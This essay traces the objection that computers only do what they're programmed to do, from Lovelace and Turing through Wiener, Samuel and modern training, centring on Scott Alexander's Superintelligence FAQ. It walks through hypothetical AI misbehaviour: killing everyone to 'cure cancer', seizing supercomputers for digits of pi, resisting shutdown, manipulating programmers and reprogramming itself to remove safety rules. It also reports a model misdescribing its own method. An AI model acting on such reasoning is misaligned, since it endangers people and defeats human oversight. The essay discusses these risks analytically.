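# "Computers only do what they're programmed to": the objection and the Superintelligence FAQ's answer

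## How does the Superintelligence FAQ answer the objection?

People who hear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous often reply that computers only do what they are programmed to do. They mean, roughly, that a machine has no purposes of its own, so any harm it does must result from someone writing bad code or giving bad orders. Ada Lovelace published a version of this objection in 1843, in notes on a mechanical computer that nobody had yet built, and the mathematician Alan Turing answered her in 1950. The objection has since reappeared in arguments about superintelligence, meaning a mind much more intelligent than any human.

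The blogger Scott Alexander addressed the objection for a lay audience in *Superintelligence FAQ*, which he posted on 20 September 2016 on LessWrong, a rationality forum that also carries a lot of writing about AI risk. He adapted the FAQ loosely from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the first three sections, Alexander argues that AI might pass quickly from below human level to far above it, and that a hostile superintelligence could probably overpower humanity. He takes up the objection in section 4, where he asks why anyone should expect such a system to be hostile.

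### The objection and the four claims inside it

Alexander states the objection as "computers only do what we command them; no more, no less." The objector concludes that superintelligence would be bad news if terrorists or an enemy country built it first, but no problem if "we" did, because we could command it to do what we want.

The everyday sentence runs together four claims:

- The machine follows its program. Its code, its stored numbers and its input (random input included) fix every step it takes.
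- The machine does only what someone specified, that is, only what some person knew how to write out in advance.
- The machine does what its makers or users intend.
- The machine originates nothing. If something new comes out of it, the credit belongs to the makers.

Even in ordinary cases, a program can follow its instructions without doing what people intended. A payroll program with a misplaced decimal point follows its code and pays everyone the wrong amount. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Christof Wolf-Brenner describes a vegetarian who orders a sandwich, forgets to mention being vegetarian, and gets ham and cheese. The cook followed the order but didn't make what the customer wanted. Wolf-Brenner also discusses a move that AlphaGo, a Go program built by the company DeepMind, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The designers intended the program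 to win at Go by the rules, and the move served that intention although none of them had thought of it or specified it.

Most people would grant that a computer follows its program. Alexander argues that this doesn't mean it does what its makers intend, and the objector needs that second claim to conclude that a superintelligence in good hands is safe.

### Curing cancer on command

Suppose the command is to cure cancer. Nobody could program every step, because anyone who knew all the steps could cure cancer without the machine. The builders would have to set a final goal and trust the system to find the intermediate actions, which in Alexander's illustration might begin with experiments on protein folding. The claim that programmers specify a computer's behaviour is then false, at least for the steps, because people specify an objective (the goal or score the system has to achieve) and the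 machine works out the actions. The machine doesn't need to learn from data to do this, since an ordinary search through possible plans would be enough.

The system also needs a rule for choosing between plans. Alexander supposes one based on how much cancer goes away, how quickly, and with what probability of success. In his example, protein folding research is very likely to cure 50% of cancers, while genetic engineering is moderately likely to cure 90%. He doesn't give numbers for these likelihoods, but the choice can depend on them. If "very likely" means 90% and "moderately likely" means 60%, genetic engineering has the higher expected share of cancers cured, at 54% compared with 45%. If "moderately likely" means 45% instead, its expected share falls to 40.5%, and protein folding research has the higher one.

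Alexander argues that a goal of that form would be very dangerous. Hacking into a nuclear base, launching the missiles and killing everyone would reduce cancer to zero, whereas medicines work only some of the time. It would also be fast, while new medicines take years, and Alexander treats it as certain to work. Because mass killing wins on all three considerations, a programmer could not fix the problem by reweighting them, for example by putting less weight on speed. The problem is that the goal omits the "thousands of different considerations" that, in Alexander's account, humans balance by instinct.

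Killing patients does not cure them, so a machine that did exactly what the words "cure cancer" mean would have no reason to fire missiles. The example works only if someone has turned the words into a measure, such as the number of cancer cases, and Alexander makes that substitution without saying so. A later rewording of section 4 for the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, *Why might we expect a superintelligence to be hostile by default?*, mostly repairs this. At the crucial point it changes the goal to "eradicating cancer" and replaces the missiles with an engineered virus. It also makes clear that "hostile" need not imply ill will here, just as engineers who flood a plain to build a dam have nothing against the ants that live on it.

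One commenter under the *Superintelligence FAQ* asked whether any evidence supports the step from "cure cancer" to nuclear war, since the two are so far apart in meaning, and suggested that designers could penalise actions too distant from the stated goal. Another replied that the early warnings assumed an AI built wholly by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward), with no prior training on language.

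### Knowing what people want

In section 4.1, Alexander accepts that such an intelligent machine would realise that nobody wants cancer cured by destroying the world. But the builders in his example programmed it to carry out a command, which was to cure cancer as effectively as possible. The command doesn't mention doing so in a way humans will like, so the machine's knowledge of what humans like doesn't affect which plan it picks, except perhaps by helping it predict who might get in the way.

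The Superintelligence FAQ supports this with an analogy. Evolution gave humans a sex drive because sex led to reproduction. Humans now understand this, but understanding it did not make them adopt reproduction as their goal. They use contraception anyway, because evolution gave them the urge for sex and not an attachment to its result.

Bostrom makes the same argument in his book. He calls the failure "perverse instantiation", according to *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. The AI does what people ask, but the easiest way to do it turns out to be destructive in a way they did not foresee. For example, an AI told to make people smile works directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry. It does this even though it knows the programmers meant something else, because its goal is to produce smiles.

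The contraception analogy describes intelligent creatures who understand the purpose behind their own drives and disregard it. One real case like this is enough to refute the idea that understanding must bring agreement, but it is little evidence of how often the same would happen in machines. The analogy is also an odd fit for the surrounding argument, because evolution issued no command and wrote no program. AISafety.info's version of this answer, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, acknowledges in a footnote that researchers debate the relevance of the comparison. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander later used the example for goals that arise in training without anyone choosing them. He distinguished these from "Sorcerer's Apprentice" failures, in which the machine pursues the goal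 people gave it but they left out the caveats. The FAQ's cancer story is a Sorcerer's Apprentice failure.

After answering the retort, Alexander returns to his opening sentence, that computers do only what people tell them. Any programmer, he writes, knows that "this is precisely the problem", because a computer follows instructions without working out what they really meant. A human told to cure cancer understands without further explanation how the task fits with laws, morals and other people's wishes.

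So Alexander accepts the objector's premise but denies that obedience brings safety. He does not argue that a superintelligence would escape its programming, become conscious, or turn against its makers out of resentment. Of the four claims, he grants that the machine follows its program, allows that people specify the goal, rejects the inference to intended behaviour, and does not address origination. He also does not reply that machines learn, as Turing and later writers do. The FAQ discusses machine learning only in section 6, among open research questions such as how to reinforce a machine stably and how to program one to learn human values. It mentions AlphaGo, but as evidence of how fast AI was progressing and as an example of a system with an internet connection.

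### Digits of pi

The cancer command involves moral considerations that a programmer could forget, but a command can also go wrong without them. Alexander's next example has no moral content. He first distinguishes closed-ended goals, which have a clear endpoint, from open-ended goals, which are to do something as much as possible. "Find the first one hundred digits of pi" is closed-ended, while "Find as many digits of pi as you can within one year" is open-ended. He reports that many computer scientists expect open-ended goals to end in disaster when nothing else counterbalances them.

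A superintelligence with that second goal would reach 1 trillion digits by the end of the year on its own hardware. It could instead spend a month working out how to seize TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which in the example calculates 200 times faster. Alexander says this would yield 200 trillion digits, but that ignores the month spent planning. With eleven months left, the total would be 200 × 11/12, or about 183 trillion.

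He remarks that this is worth attempting even with a small chance of failure. His figures support something a good deal stronger, namely that it is worth attempting with a small chance of success. Let *p* be the probability that the seizure works, and assume that the system maximises the expected number of digits and calculates none during the month of preparation. If failure means that people shut it off with nothing to show, the attempt is worth 183*p* trillion digits against a sure 1 trillion. It pays whenever *p* is above 1/183, roughly 0.55%. If failure costs only the month, the system still ends the year with 11/12 of a trillion digits, and the condition is

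183.3*p* + 0.917(1 − *p*) > 1,

which holds for any *p* above roughly 0.05%, or about one chance in 2,200. Neither threshold is in the FAQ; both follow from its numbers.

Controlling every computer in the world would yield even more digits than controlling one supercomputer, and controlling human civilisation would let the machine direct people to build more computers. An instruction with no malice or obvious mistake in it has given the machine a reason to take over the world. The machine also has a reason to resist correction, since it would produce no more digits if it were switched off or reprogrammed. Alexander draws here on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that systems with very different final goals will share certain subgoals, including preserving themselves and acquiring power.

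The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the system cares only about the average outcome. If it instead valued every doubling of the digit count equally, it would need about a 1.6% chance of success when failure means losing a month, and it would refuse any gamble that might leave it with no digits at all. *Superintelligence 12* mentions risk-averse preferences and short time horizons as features that should make ambitious plans less attractive. But the same summary reports Bostrom's worry that even a closed-ended goal may not be safe, because a machine told to make exactly ten paperclips could go on using resources indefinitely to become more certain that there are ten.

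Section 5 of the FAQ considers some fixes. One is to add a rule to the command, making it "cure cancer, but don't kill anybody". Alexander imagines the machine comparing two strategies. It can obey the rule and have a 50% chance of a cure within five years, or reprogram itself to remove the rule and have a 100% chance today. This fits poorly with his premise. A machine that does exactly what people tell it would obey the prohibition as literally as the goal, and his story works only if the designers have built the system to pursue the goal, with the rule as an obstacle. His other example doesn't need this assumption. A machine that releases a deadly virus might satisfy the wording of the rule because the virus did the killing. Tightening the wording to "without causing any humans to die" could rule out real cures too, since among a million people saved, one will probably go on to commit a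 murder.

Another proposed fix is to tell the machine to cure cancer the way its programmer wants. Alexander replies that it might be quicker for the machine to manipulate the programmer into wanting something easy than to do medical research. He answers "Maybe" to whether a more careful version would work, one that ties the machine to what people want now, before any tampering with their brains.

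### A test on readers

Alexander also tried to find out whether essays like this change minds. Two days after the FAQ went up, he called for volunteers in *AI Persuasion Experiment*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He explained that he had been working on a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether existing ones were better. About 3,000 people took part. The last digit of their birth date decided which of five essays they read: a draft of the FAQ, one of three other essays on AI risk, or a control essay on whether we live in a simulation.

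Alexander published the results in October 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of the effect remained after a month. The four AI essays did significantly better than the control but did not differ significantly from one another. The sample was not neutral, since the volunteers were readers of his blog and 60% of them already knew the debate at least fairly well. A commenter also pointed out that the volunteers could easily tell an AI essay from the control and might have raised their answers out of politeness.

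The experiment tested whole essays, so it cannot isolate the effect of Alexander's answer to the objection. It came closest to measuring that effect with a secondary question about how likely a superintelligent AI would be to turn hostile to humanity. The average answer rose from 6.4 to 6.8.

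## What did Lovelace claim, and how did Turing reply?

The objection that Alexander answers goes back to a remark about the Analytical Engine, an entirely mechanical general-purpose computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but never finished building. It was to hold numbers on columns of discs and do arithmetic in a unit called the mill. Punched cards like those of the Jacquard silk loom would determine which operation came next and which columns it used.

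Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer, described the design in an 1842 article in French. Ada Lovelace translated it the next year and added seven notes that together were longer than the article. The sentences people still quote come near the beginning of the last note, Note G, in her *Notes by the Translator* (1843).

Lovelace opens Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. People tend to overrate a new thing, she writes, and then to undervalue it when it falls short of what they imagined. The engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." She allows that it can follow analysis (roughly, algebra and calculus) but denies that it can anticipate "any analytical relations or truths." It is meant to make available what people already know. She adds that it would probably also help science indirectly,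 because mathematicians would have to recast their formulas to suit the machine and come to understand them better.

Lovelace's remark is about one machine, the Analytical Engine, and does not contain the word "only." A century later, people disputed whether she meant "only."

### What ordering the engine meant

Lovelace ends Note G with a worked example, a program for the Bernoulli numbers. These are coefficients in the series for *x*/(e^*x* − 1), and they follow no obvious pattern: 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30, 5/66 and so on. In her numbering they are B₁, B₃, B₅, and she derives an equation that links each one to those before it:

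0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The A's depend only on *n*. When *n* is 1, A₀ is −1/6, so B₁ must be 1/6. When *n* is 2, A₀ is −3/10 and A₁ is 2, so B₃ is 3/10 − 2 × 1/6, which is −1/30. The engine would continue this way, using each result to compute the next.

By Lovelace's count, the first number takes nine operation cards, the second fourteen and the third twenty-five. After that, the engine needs no new operation cards because it can repeat a group of eleven operations as often as necessary. Its next step can also depend on a result it has just calculated. Operation 7 is a subtraction that gives zero if *n* is 1 and a larger number otherwise. If it gives zero, the engine stores the finished result and either stops or starts again with *n* = 2. Otherwise, it continues the calculation.

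Someone had to know the equation and lay out the operations, but nobody had to know the answers. Lovelace chose the example for that reason. In a letter of July 1843, which *An Enchantress of Number?* quotes, she told Babbage that she wanted a case the engine could work out without its "having been worked out by human head & hands first". (Historians disagree about how much of the mathematics was hers. Babbage recalled that he wrote out the algebra and that she caught a serious mistake in it.)

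She had already made the general point in Note F, saying that it is enough to know the series of operations. She adds that people might even invent formulas arbitrarily and get results that "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement." In Note A she grants that the cards may give the engine "wrong orders" even if the mechanism itself never errs. So of the four claims in the everyday objection, Lovelace holds that the machine follows its program and that it originates nothing, but not that its makers can foresee its results or that it will do what they intend.

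### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

In the 1940s, Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist who was among the first people in Britain to work with electronic computers, turned her remark into an objection to thinking machines. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* to protest against newspapers calling these machines electronic brains. The machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", he wrote in the letter, which is quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). He found Lovelace's notes afterwards and cited them in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* as an earlier and neater statement of his view. He explained that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand.

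Gonçalves reports in *Can machines think?* that Hartree went on to say Lovelace's words do not rule out equipment that thinks for itself, perhaps through a conditioned reflex that could serve as a basis for learning. Hartree called this a "stimulating and exciting question". He claimed only that the machines of the time, built or planned, did not seem to have this ability.

The dispute was partly about what computers were for. Gonçalves writes in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that Hartree valued their speed and had uses such as physics, logistics and warfare in mind, while Turing was interested in biology and cognition. Hartree also raised a political concern, saying in a newspaper interview in November 1946 that the fashion for decrying human reason led straight to Nazism.

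Turing gave his first answer in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He agreed that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake. He also agreed that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, but he asked why they should always use them that way. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought it could do so if it were allowed to alter its own instructions. Gonçalves finds no mention of learning in Turing's remarks on machine intelligence before November 1946, when the exchange with Hartree began, and concludes that Hartree's challenge helped turn Turing towards it. The timing fits, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

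In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948, Turing argued that calling a machine's intelligence a mere reflection of its creator's is like giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased that the teaching worked, but cannot claim the results without having passed them on to the pupil. A pupil who is given Lovelace's equation and uses it to calculate the next Bernoulli number has discovered very little, even if the teacher did not know the answer. The comparison supports crediting a machine only when it has found something that its makers did not supply, such as a method of its own.

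### Turing's replies in 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator types questions to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The sixth is "Lady Lovelace's Objection", which he quotes from Hartree's book.

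Turing begins by agreeing with Hartree that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe the engine could think for itself. It does not follow that the engine lacked the ability. This point is fair and modest, since it leaves the question open, as Hartree did.

In his next reply, Turing calls a machine "discrete-state" if it moves in jumps from one definite state to another, so that a table can list what it will do in each state for each input. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any such machine by following the table. The Analytical Engine was a digital computer, so if some discrete-state machine can learn or think for itself, the engine could have done the same with suitable programming and enough storage and speed.

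Turing's argument shows that brass wheels and punched cards are no special obstacle, but its conclusion depends on some discrete-state machine having the ability in question. He doesn't show that any does, and he says elsewhere in the paper that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine. Someone would also have to write the imitating program. Lovelace could accept the whole argument and reply that nobody yet knew how to order a machine to do the imitating.

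Turing then considers a variant of the objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He replies with the saying that there is nothing new under the sun. Nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from something they were taught, or from following well-known principles. He offers this only as a way to parry the objection "for a moment", and it does little more. Machines can't be ruled out merely because their abilities came from somewhere, since human abilities did too, but the reply leaves open whether a machine has ever used teaching and known principles as a good scientist does.

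Turing spends longest on a variant he thinks better, the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He says machines surprise him very often, usually because he has calculated carelessly or not at all. He might assume that the voltage in one place is the same as in another, forget that he assumed it, and be astonished by the result. He expects a critic to say that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind and is no credit to the machine. He answers that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

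The voltage story is a poor example, since a leaking roof can surprise its owner in the same way. Turing makes a much better point when he turns to why people suppose that machines can't surprise us. He thinks they assume that a mind which knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Lovelace's own program is a counterexample, since someone could learn all twenty-five cards by heart and have no idea what the fiftieth Bernoulli number is. Later in the paper, Turing describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answers any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defies anyone to study the replies and predict the answer to an untried number. This is even harder than predicting the result of Lovelace's program, because the observer doesn't have the program.

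This refutes the idea that programmers always know what their programs will do. But Lovelace did not hold that view, and a machine can produce a number nobody expected without originating anything.

### The child machine

Turing returns to Lovelace in the last section of the paper, where he asks how anyone could program a computer to do well at the imitation game. He guesses that the computer would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He can write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He concludes that a faster method seems desirable.

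Turing suggests writing a program that simulates a child's mind and educating it. He hopes a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the starting program would be fairly easy to write. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compares this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expects it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

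Part of the machine's education would use rewards and punishments. The designers would build the machine so that a punishment signal makes whatever came just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes it more likely. Turing says this does not assume the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

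Turing also saw that a teacher can convey little through rewards and punishments alone, because the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the machine should also learn to take orders in some language. In one version, its designers make it act on any command it has classed as well established. If it has already classed everything the teacher says as true, it does its homework when the teacher tells it to.

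Turing himself asks how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answers that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which normally stays the same while Congress passes and repeals laws under it.

Turing gives no worked example, but a simple machine shows what he means. Suppose its permanent rule is to make the move with the highest stored score, then add a point to that score after a reward and subtract one after a punishment. The scores for moves A and B both start at zero, and the machine begins with A. The teacher punishes A once and rewards B from then on, so the machine makes move B every time after the first. "Make move B" has become a rule of its behaviour, though no programmer wrote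 it and enough punishment would overturn it. The permanent rule has not changed, and the machine has followed its program throughout.

Anyone can see what teaching has done to a machine with two moves, but Turing expects the teacher of a larger machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In an ordinary calculation, by contrast, people aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given the teacher's ignorance, he finds it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He adds that learned processes do not give completely certain results, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them.

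This reply answers Lovelace more directly than the others because it addresses her words "know how". The teacher knows how to order the machine to learn, but may not know how to write out what it ends up doing. Lovelace's sentence could be read broadly enough to cover this, since people did give the order to learn. But in her example, knowing how to order the engine meant setting out each operation, and on that reading her claim would no longer be true of everything the machine could do.

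### Surprise and origination

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues that Turing changed the subject when he turned to surprise. Lovelace wrote about originating something and never mentioned surprise, and neither implies the other. A rainbow can surprise people although it originates nothing, and someone may not be surprised when a brilliant friend proves an original theorem. In Delacroix's view, originating something means trying to challenge what other people expect while still making sense to them. She therefore denies that AlphaGo originated anything with its celebrated move against Lee Sedol, and she thinks the Go experts did when they saw that the move upset their assumptions about strategy.

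Delacroix is right that Turing's 1950 reply about surprise does not answer Lovelace's claim about originating. His passage on learning is a better answer. A child machine's behaviour can come from a history of teaching that no designer planned in detail, which weakens the case for giving the designer all the credit. Delacroix thinks such learning may let a machine operate without supervision but does not give it the grasp of shared expectations that originality needs.

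That is a demanding standard, and like surprise, it doesn't appear in Lovelace's notes. Lovelace comes closest to explaining "originate" in her next point, that the engine cannot anticipate mathematical relations or truths. A machine that found an important theorem without being told how to reach it would seem to pass that test, whether or not it was trying to challenge anyone's expectations.

### The broadcasts of 1951

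In May 1951 the BBC broadcast talks by Hartree, Turing and the Manchester mathematician Max Newman in a series on computers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) traces Lovelace's remark through all three. Hartree told listeners that her words "still apply", but he added an "only" when he quoted them, so that the machine could do only what people know how to order it to do. Newman thought people should receive this "with some reserve", because even programs of moderate length can run in ways their authors cannot predict.

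Turing returned to her wording a week later, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He quotes Lovelace as saying that the machine can do "whatever" we know how to order it to do, and admits that the rest of her passage tempts one to read this as "only". He thinks the "only" reading is false. A machine can do only what we *do* order it to perform, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but we don't have to know what our orders will lead to. He compares this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the person who planted it understands germination.

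He then makes a point about origination that he had not made in 1950. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers did not expect, Turing would be inclined to say that the machine "had originated something", rather than that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality was all ours. The word "interesting" excludes the voltage mistakes, but the test still depends partly on what the programmers failed to foresee. Two teams could run the same program and get the same result, and the machine would count as having originated something only for the team that had not expected it. Turing offers this as an inclination and does not argue that it is what "originate" means.

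Near the end of the talk, Turing turned to why people dislike the idea of thinking machines. Such a machine might be more intelligent than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would feel greatly humbled. He considered the danger remote, "but not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

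He went further in another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point* places the remark in a discussion of whether building such machines would be sensible, just after Turing teased intellectuals about their fear of losing their jobs. The tone makes it hard to tell how literally he meant the prediction. He based it on the machines' abilities and did not say what goals they would have, whereas Alexander's pi example starts from a goal that people gave the machine.

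## Does a machine that learns still only do what it is programmed to do?

Turing managed to teach his child machine only a few things. Developers now build almost every leading AI system by training it, which means a program adjusts the system's stored numbers (its parameters) to improve its score on data or tasks. Whether such a system still does only what people programmed it to do depends on which parts of it the programmers write.

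### A model with one parameter

Take a model that has a single parameter, *w*, and predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*. The programmer starts *w* at 0 and supplies one training example, in which *x* is 2 and *y* is 6. The programmer also chooses a score, here the squared error (*wx* − *y*)², and writes a rule for lowering it. The usual rule, gradient descent, works out how steeply the error rises as *w* increases and then moves *w* a little the other way:

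new *w* = *w* − 0.05 × 2*x*(*wx* − *y*)

The step size, 0.05, is also the programmer's choice. At the start the model predicts 0, which is 6 too low. The slope is 2 × 2 × (0 − 6) = −24, so *w* goes up by 1.2. The model now predicts 2.4. The error is smaller, so *w* goes up by less, 0.72, to 1.92. The next step takes it to 2.352. Every step closes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, and after twenty steps *w* is about 0.0001 away.

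Given *x* = 5, the trained model predicts 15. Nobody typed in the 3 or the 15. If the programmer changes *y* to −6 without changing the code, *w* goes from 0 to −1.2, −1.92, −2.352 and approaches −3, so the model predicts −15 instead.

The programmer could have divided 6 by 2 and typed in 3, but working out values by hand soon becomes impractical as examples and parameters are added. With a second example, in which *x* is 1 and *y* is 5, the value with the lowest total error is 3.4, which fits neither example exactly. With billions of parameters and a large part of the internet as data, nobody could work out the values by hand or say what most of them are for.

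### From one parameter to a language model

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way. At first the task is to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. The model gives every candidate a probability. The score is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, so lower is better. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 1%, it scores 4.6; at 50% it would score 0.7. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts all the parameters in the directions that would have lowered the score, and the program moves on to more text.

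A language model can learn that Paris is the capital of France, how to rhyme, and how to continue a proof without a programmer writing any of this into its code. Training tends to produce parameters that capture these things because such parameters predict text better.

A model that only predicts text will continue a question with more questions if that is what usually follows. Developers therefore train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers use its predictions to score the first model's answers. Developers also set tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Turing's rewards and punishments worked on the same principle. He worried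 that they convey very little information, a problem that next-word prediction largely avoids because every word of the text provides a correction.

Developers can print out every parameter of the finished model, but they can learn little from this about what it will do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's models produced particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. No programmer had written the method it used, and its description of that method was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tools gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

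### Wiener and Samuel

The argument over whether learning changes anything is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People often took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed the danger. Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limits, which can make them both effective and dangerous.

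Wiener's main evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces lost and mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games that were won, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such programs played markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He admitted that the list of factors was rigid and that the programs were clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. But their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and he thought even their weighting of the factors showed originality.

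Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried that they might understand it only years after it had acted, too late to stop it. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice having to search his master's library for the right spell while the water rises. He also imagined a machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy the country would not survive. That example connects the learning argument to Alexander's later argument in the FAQ that a machine may pursue exactly the wrong goal because people gave it that goal.

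Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* that September. He had written a checkers program that learned, and *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his experiments. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints some of the refutation. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel wrote. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

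Samuel is right that the checkers program needed no will of its own, but Wiener's argument does not depend on its having one. Samuel also concedes a good deal with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. In the one-parameter model, the 3 follows from the example by a rule the programmer wrote, so Samuel can say that someone put it in. But in that sense, people "put in" everything that follows from the rules and the data, whether or not anybody knows what that is, including the moves with which a program beats its own author. Knowing that someone put a behavior in, in this sense, is therefore no reassurance about what the machine will do next.

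Wiener also overreached when he said that the checkers programs had escaped "the completely effective control" of their makers. A programmer who loses every game can still switch the computer off at any time. Wiener's evidence shows that the makers could not predict what their programs would do. That becomes a loss of control only when the machine acts faster than people can respond, or when they cannot undo what it has done.

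Samuel did not change his mind. He began *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) by saying that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. He added that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, partly because he expected them always to be severely limited. Samuel's verdict was reasonable for the machines of 1981, but it is weak evidence about far more capable ones, as Wiener's mistaken forecast suggests.

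### Learning is programmed too

Samuel's main point applies beyond checkers. People choose the learning rule, the data and the objective, and these choices affect the result. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the one-parameter model overshoots by more each time and never settles. All the choices people make, together with any random numbers the program uses, determine the final parameters. A writer in The American Scholar defends Lovelace on similar grounds, arguing that a computer still does only "whatever we know how to order it to do", through elementary operations on 1s and 0s.

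This is a good defence of the first of the four claims in the everyday objection. The machine follows its program while it learns and afterwards, as Turing said when he explained how a machine with fixed rules could learn.

The second claim, that the machine does only what someone specified, is false of most of what a language model does. The developers know how to program every multiplication, but they don't know which numbers to multiply until training has found them. The people who wrote the training text didn't specify the model's behavior either, since most of them weren't instructing a machine. Choosing what goes into training doesn't specify the result, just as choosing two dogs to breed doesn't specify their puppies.

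Either way, the rejoinder doesn't support the third claim, that the machine does what its makers intend. Samuel wanted a program that won at checkers, and he got one that won with moves he hadn't specified. But training can also produce behaviour that nobody wants, for instance when the score rewards the wrong thing.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, called it "intuitively obvious, indubitably true" that computers can do only what they are programmed to do, but said that none of the usual conclusions follow (Creative Computing reprinted the passage without his name in 1977). People can think and create, he argued, because of a program that biology gives them and experience changes, and a computer that thought and created would also do so because of its program. Simon is right if "programmed" means only that the machine follows its program. The claim sounds reassuring because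 listeners take it to be about what somebody specified or intended.

### The Lovelace Test

The fourth claim, origination, needs its own argument, because an outcome can be unspecified without being anyone's creation. For example, nobody specifies what a pair of dice will show, but the dice don't originate the result.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to say what more is needed. They thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people, and that the programmers knew perfectly well they were doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that they found Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because computers that surprise people through carelessness or faults have not originated anything. Their alternative, the Lovelace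 Test, has three conditions, which Riedl (2014) sets out in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*:

- The machine produces some output.
- It does so by a process it can repeat, so the output is not a hardware fluke.
- The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The second condition rules out outputs caused by hardware faults. Riedl notes the criticism that the third makes the test impossible to pass, since anyone able to build a machine could, with enough time, explain what it did. On this view, a machine that learns would fail too, because its designer could work out what data led to the output.

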